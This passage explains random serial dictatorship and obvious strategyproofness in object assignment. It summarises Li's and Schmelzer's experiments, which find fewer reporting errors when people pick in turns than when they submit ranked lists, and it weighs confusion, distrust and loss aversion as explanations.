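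Li shows that an obviously dominant strategy is one that a person can recognise without comparing reports case by case. Suppose someone knows which objects each report can lead to, but not how the results of different reports compare in each case. With three agents and three objects, every list can lead to every object under RSD, depending on the draw and the other lists. The same is true of the Boston mechanism, where an honest ranking can be a mistake. This person can't tell the two mechanisms apart, so they can't know that an honest ranking is safe under RSD.

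Ordinary strategyproofness averages over the draw, but obvious dominance takes the worst case over both the draw and the other agents' reports. Obvious strategyproofness therefore also implies that no group of agents can change their choices so that every member does strictly better in the same draw.

A group may still gain by coordinating before the draw. In the earlier example, where agents 1 and 2 rank a > b > c > d and agents 3 and 4 rank b > a > c > d, all four prefer the coin tosses to RSD. They could get the same chances under RSD as under the coin tosses by agreeing that 1 and 2 never take b and that 3 and 4 never take a. But if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, then b is still available when agent 2 chooses, and agent 2 must take c to keep the promise.

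Some strategyproof rules have no obviously strategyproof version. In top trading cycles with three agents, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 hold a, b and c, and agent 1 ranks b > c > a. If agent 1 asks for b, agents 2 and 3 may trade with each other and leave agent 1 with a. If agent 1 asks for c, agent 3 may want a, and agent 1 then gets c. So agent 1 has no obviously dominant choice when going first, and neither do the others, for the same reason. Li proves that no procedure makes top trading cycles obviously strategyproof with three or more agents. However, top trading cycles with randomly assigned objects gives every agent the same chances as RSD, so organisers who want those chances can let agents choose in a random order.

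Pycia and Troyan's uniqueness theorem concerns this turn-taking version, and *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* presents the theorem as an explanation of why the mechanism is so popular. Pycia and Troyan also proposed a stricter test, strong obvious strategyproofness, under which agents needn't plan even their own later moves. The turn-taking version passes this test because each agent makes only one real choice.

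A task with an obviously dominant strategy can still be difficult in other ways. Li points out that every multiple-choice maths quiz has such a strategy, which is to tick the right answers.

### Lists against turns in the laboratory

Li compared the two versions of RSD at Ohio State University in 2015. The 144 participants were in groups of four, and each group played ten rounds of one version. In every round, everyone could see the values of four money prizes, which were between $0 and $1.25. Each player learned a priority score from 1 to 10, and players with higher scores chose first. Half the groups ranked the four prizes on a list within 90 seconds, and the other half took turns picking a prize. The instructions didn't include the best strategy.

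In 2017 Li added a one-round version with stakes twelve times as high and 404 new participants. The table gives the share of games that ended differently than they would have if everyone had played the dominant strategy.

| | Lists | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 5 | 43% | 8% |
| Rounds 6 to 10 | 29% | 7% |
| One round, higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

In the ten-round version, 29 percent of the lists were wrong, even though players only had to put four sums of money in order. The most common mistake, swapping the two highest prizes, accounted for only 18 percent of the wrong lists. In the one-round version, a third of the lists were wrong, and the players who submitted them earned $2.30 less on average than they would have with a correct list.

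The same participants had earlier played auctions, where Li also found larger errors in the format that was strategyproof but not obviously strategyproof. This makes it less likely that something specific to RSD caused the difference.

Counting games exaggerates the gap between the formats, because a player has more chances to make a mistake when ranking four prizes than when picking one. Schmelzer (2018), in *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*, tried to correct for this. In the turn-taking version, participants said in advance what they would take from each of four sets, containing four, three, two and one objects, without knowing which set would count.

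Schmelzer ran an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin with 228 participants in groups of four and a single round for each mechanism. Each participant received a ranking of the objects and earned 10, 7, 4 or 1 euros for their first, second, third or last choice. Everyone knew everyone else's ranking. Some groups used top trading cycles with randomly assigned objects, and participants drew up their lists before learning which object they held.

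| Format | Groups | Participants who played the dominant strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, lists | 23 | 53% |
| RSD, lists | 18 | 86% |
| RSD in turns, counting only the choice that mattered | 16 | 95% |
| RSD in turns, counting all four choices | 16 | 78% |

Taking turns does better than submitting lists, as in Li's experiment, when only the choice that mattered is counted, but not when all four choices are counted. The second result deserves less weight, because choosing from four hypothetical sets at once is harder than choosing from one real set. Schmelzer concedes that the procedure is obviously strategyproof only if people think about each set separately. In practice an agent taking a turn faces one set, so the 95 percent figure is closer to what organisers could expect.

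The gap between top trading cycles and RSD with lists is larger, and obvious strategyproofness doesn't predict it, since neither format is obviously strategyproof. Of the 43 participants who misreported under top trading cycles, 26 put their second choice first. Schmelzer simulated 10,000 draws with the submitted lists and estimated that 72 percent of the RSD groups would reach the highest possible total earnings, compared with 39 percent of the groups using top trading cycles.

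### Confusion, distrust or preference?

If people misreport because of their preferences over lotteries, they should do so equally often in mechanisms that give them the same lotteries. RSD and top trading cycles with randomly assigned initial objects give the same lotteries, so loss aversion can't easily explain why 47 percent of participants misreported in one and 14 percent in the other. Participants may have expected others to misreport more under top trading cycles, which would change the lotteries, but this doesn't explain why others would misreport more.

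Loss aversion better explains the difference between submitting lists and taking turns. In Li's experiment, a player with a priority score of 5 had only about a 9 percent chance of choosing first. Swapping the top two prizes on a list gives up that chance of getting the top prize, but if the others rank honestly, a player whose loss-aversion coefficient λ is above 2.1 is better off doing so. When players take turns, the same player picks the best prize available, as the theory predicts.

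With λ = 2.25, however, the swap is worth only about 1 percent of the difference between the two prizes, or less than a cent in the ten-round version. Losing $2.30 is also a high price for avoiding long shots when neighbouring prizes in the one-round version differed by $4.20 on average, although a single list can give up several chances. Schmelzer found no significant link between participants' risk aversion and honesty. Risk aversion isn't the same as loss aversion, but the result gives little support to the idea that cautious people misreport on purpose.

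Confusion explains more of the evidence. Schmelzer used two short games to measure how well participants could reason about other people's possible choices. In one, two players each guess a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closer to two thirds of their average wins. The lower guess always wins, so 0 is the best choice. All 15 participants who chose 0 also played the dominant strategy in the assignment mechanism.

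In the other game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 requires no thought about the other player. Of the 22 participants who did so, 20 played the dominant strategy, compared with 138 of the other 192 (72 percent). Truthful reporting was therefore common both among people who reasoned perfectly and among people who hardly tried to outguess others. Those in between made most of the mistakes, perhaps because they looked for a clever move where none exists. The groups at the extremes are small, and the games are rough measures of reasoning.

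Standard models of limited reasoning don't predict these mistakes. As Li notes, most of these models assume that people understand the rules but misjudge what others will do, and under a strategyproof mechanism such misjudgements don't change which report is best. Participants must be misunderstanding the mechanism itself, for instance by treating it as if it were the Boston mechanism, where ranking a popular object first can make you lose your second choice.

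Distrust can look the same to an observer. An agent who suspects that the organisers have rigged the order of choosing still has no reason to lie, because honesty is optimal under RSD whatever the order is. They have a reason only if they suspect that their list affects their place in the order, or that the organisers won't follow the rules. Such suspicions are sometimes reasonable. Li mentions that Google's advertising materials for one of its auctions appeared to imply that it was strategyproof when it wasn't.

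Taking turns reduces the need for trust. Li proves that the obviously strategyproof rules are exactly those that organisers can carry out by making each agent only promises whose violation that agent could detect. When agents take turns under RSD, the organisers promise each one "you may have any object on this table". Someone who hands in a list and later receives c must trust the organisers that a and b had already been taken. The better results from taking turns could therefore reflect distrust of the list version, confusion about it, or both, and neither experiment asked participants whether they believed the rules.

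People also misreport outside the laboratory. Medical graduates in the United States get their first jobs through a clearinghouse that gives them essentially no reason to misreport, and the choice affects years of their lives. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, reports that 17 percent of them said they had submitted an untruthful list, and that 23 percent submitted one in an experiment with money at stake.

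Telling people that honesty is best may not be enough. Schmelzer cites field research by Avinatan Hassidim and colleagues, who found that people still fail to recognise the dominant strategy when they have information about it. When a few dozen people are dividing up dormitory rooms, it may be easier to gather them and let them choose in turn. Groups of four in Li's experiment took 40 seconds on average to do this, but it would take much longer in a school district, which would have to call thousands of families one at a time.
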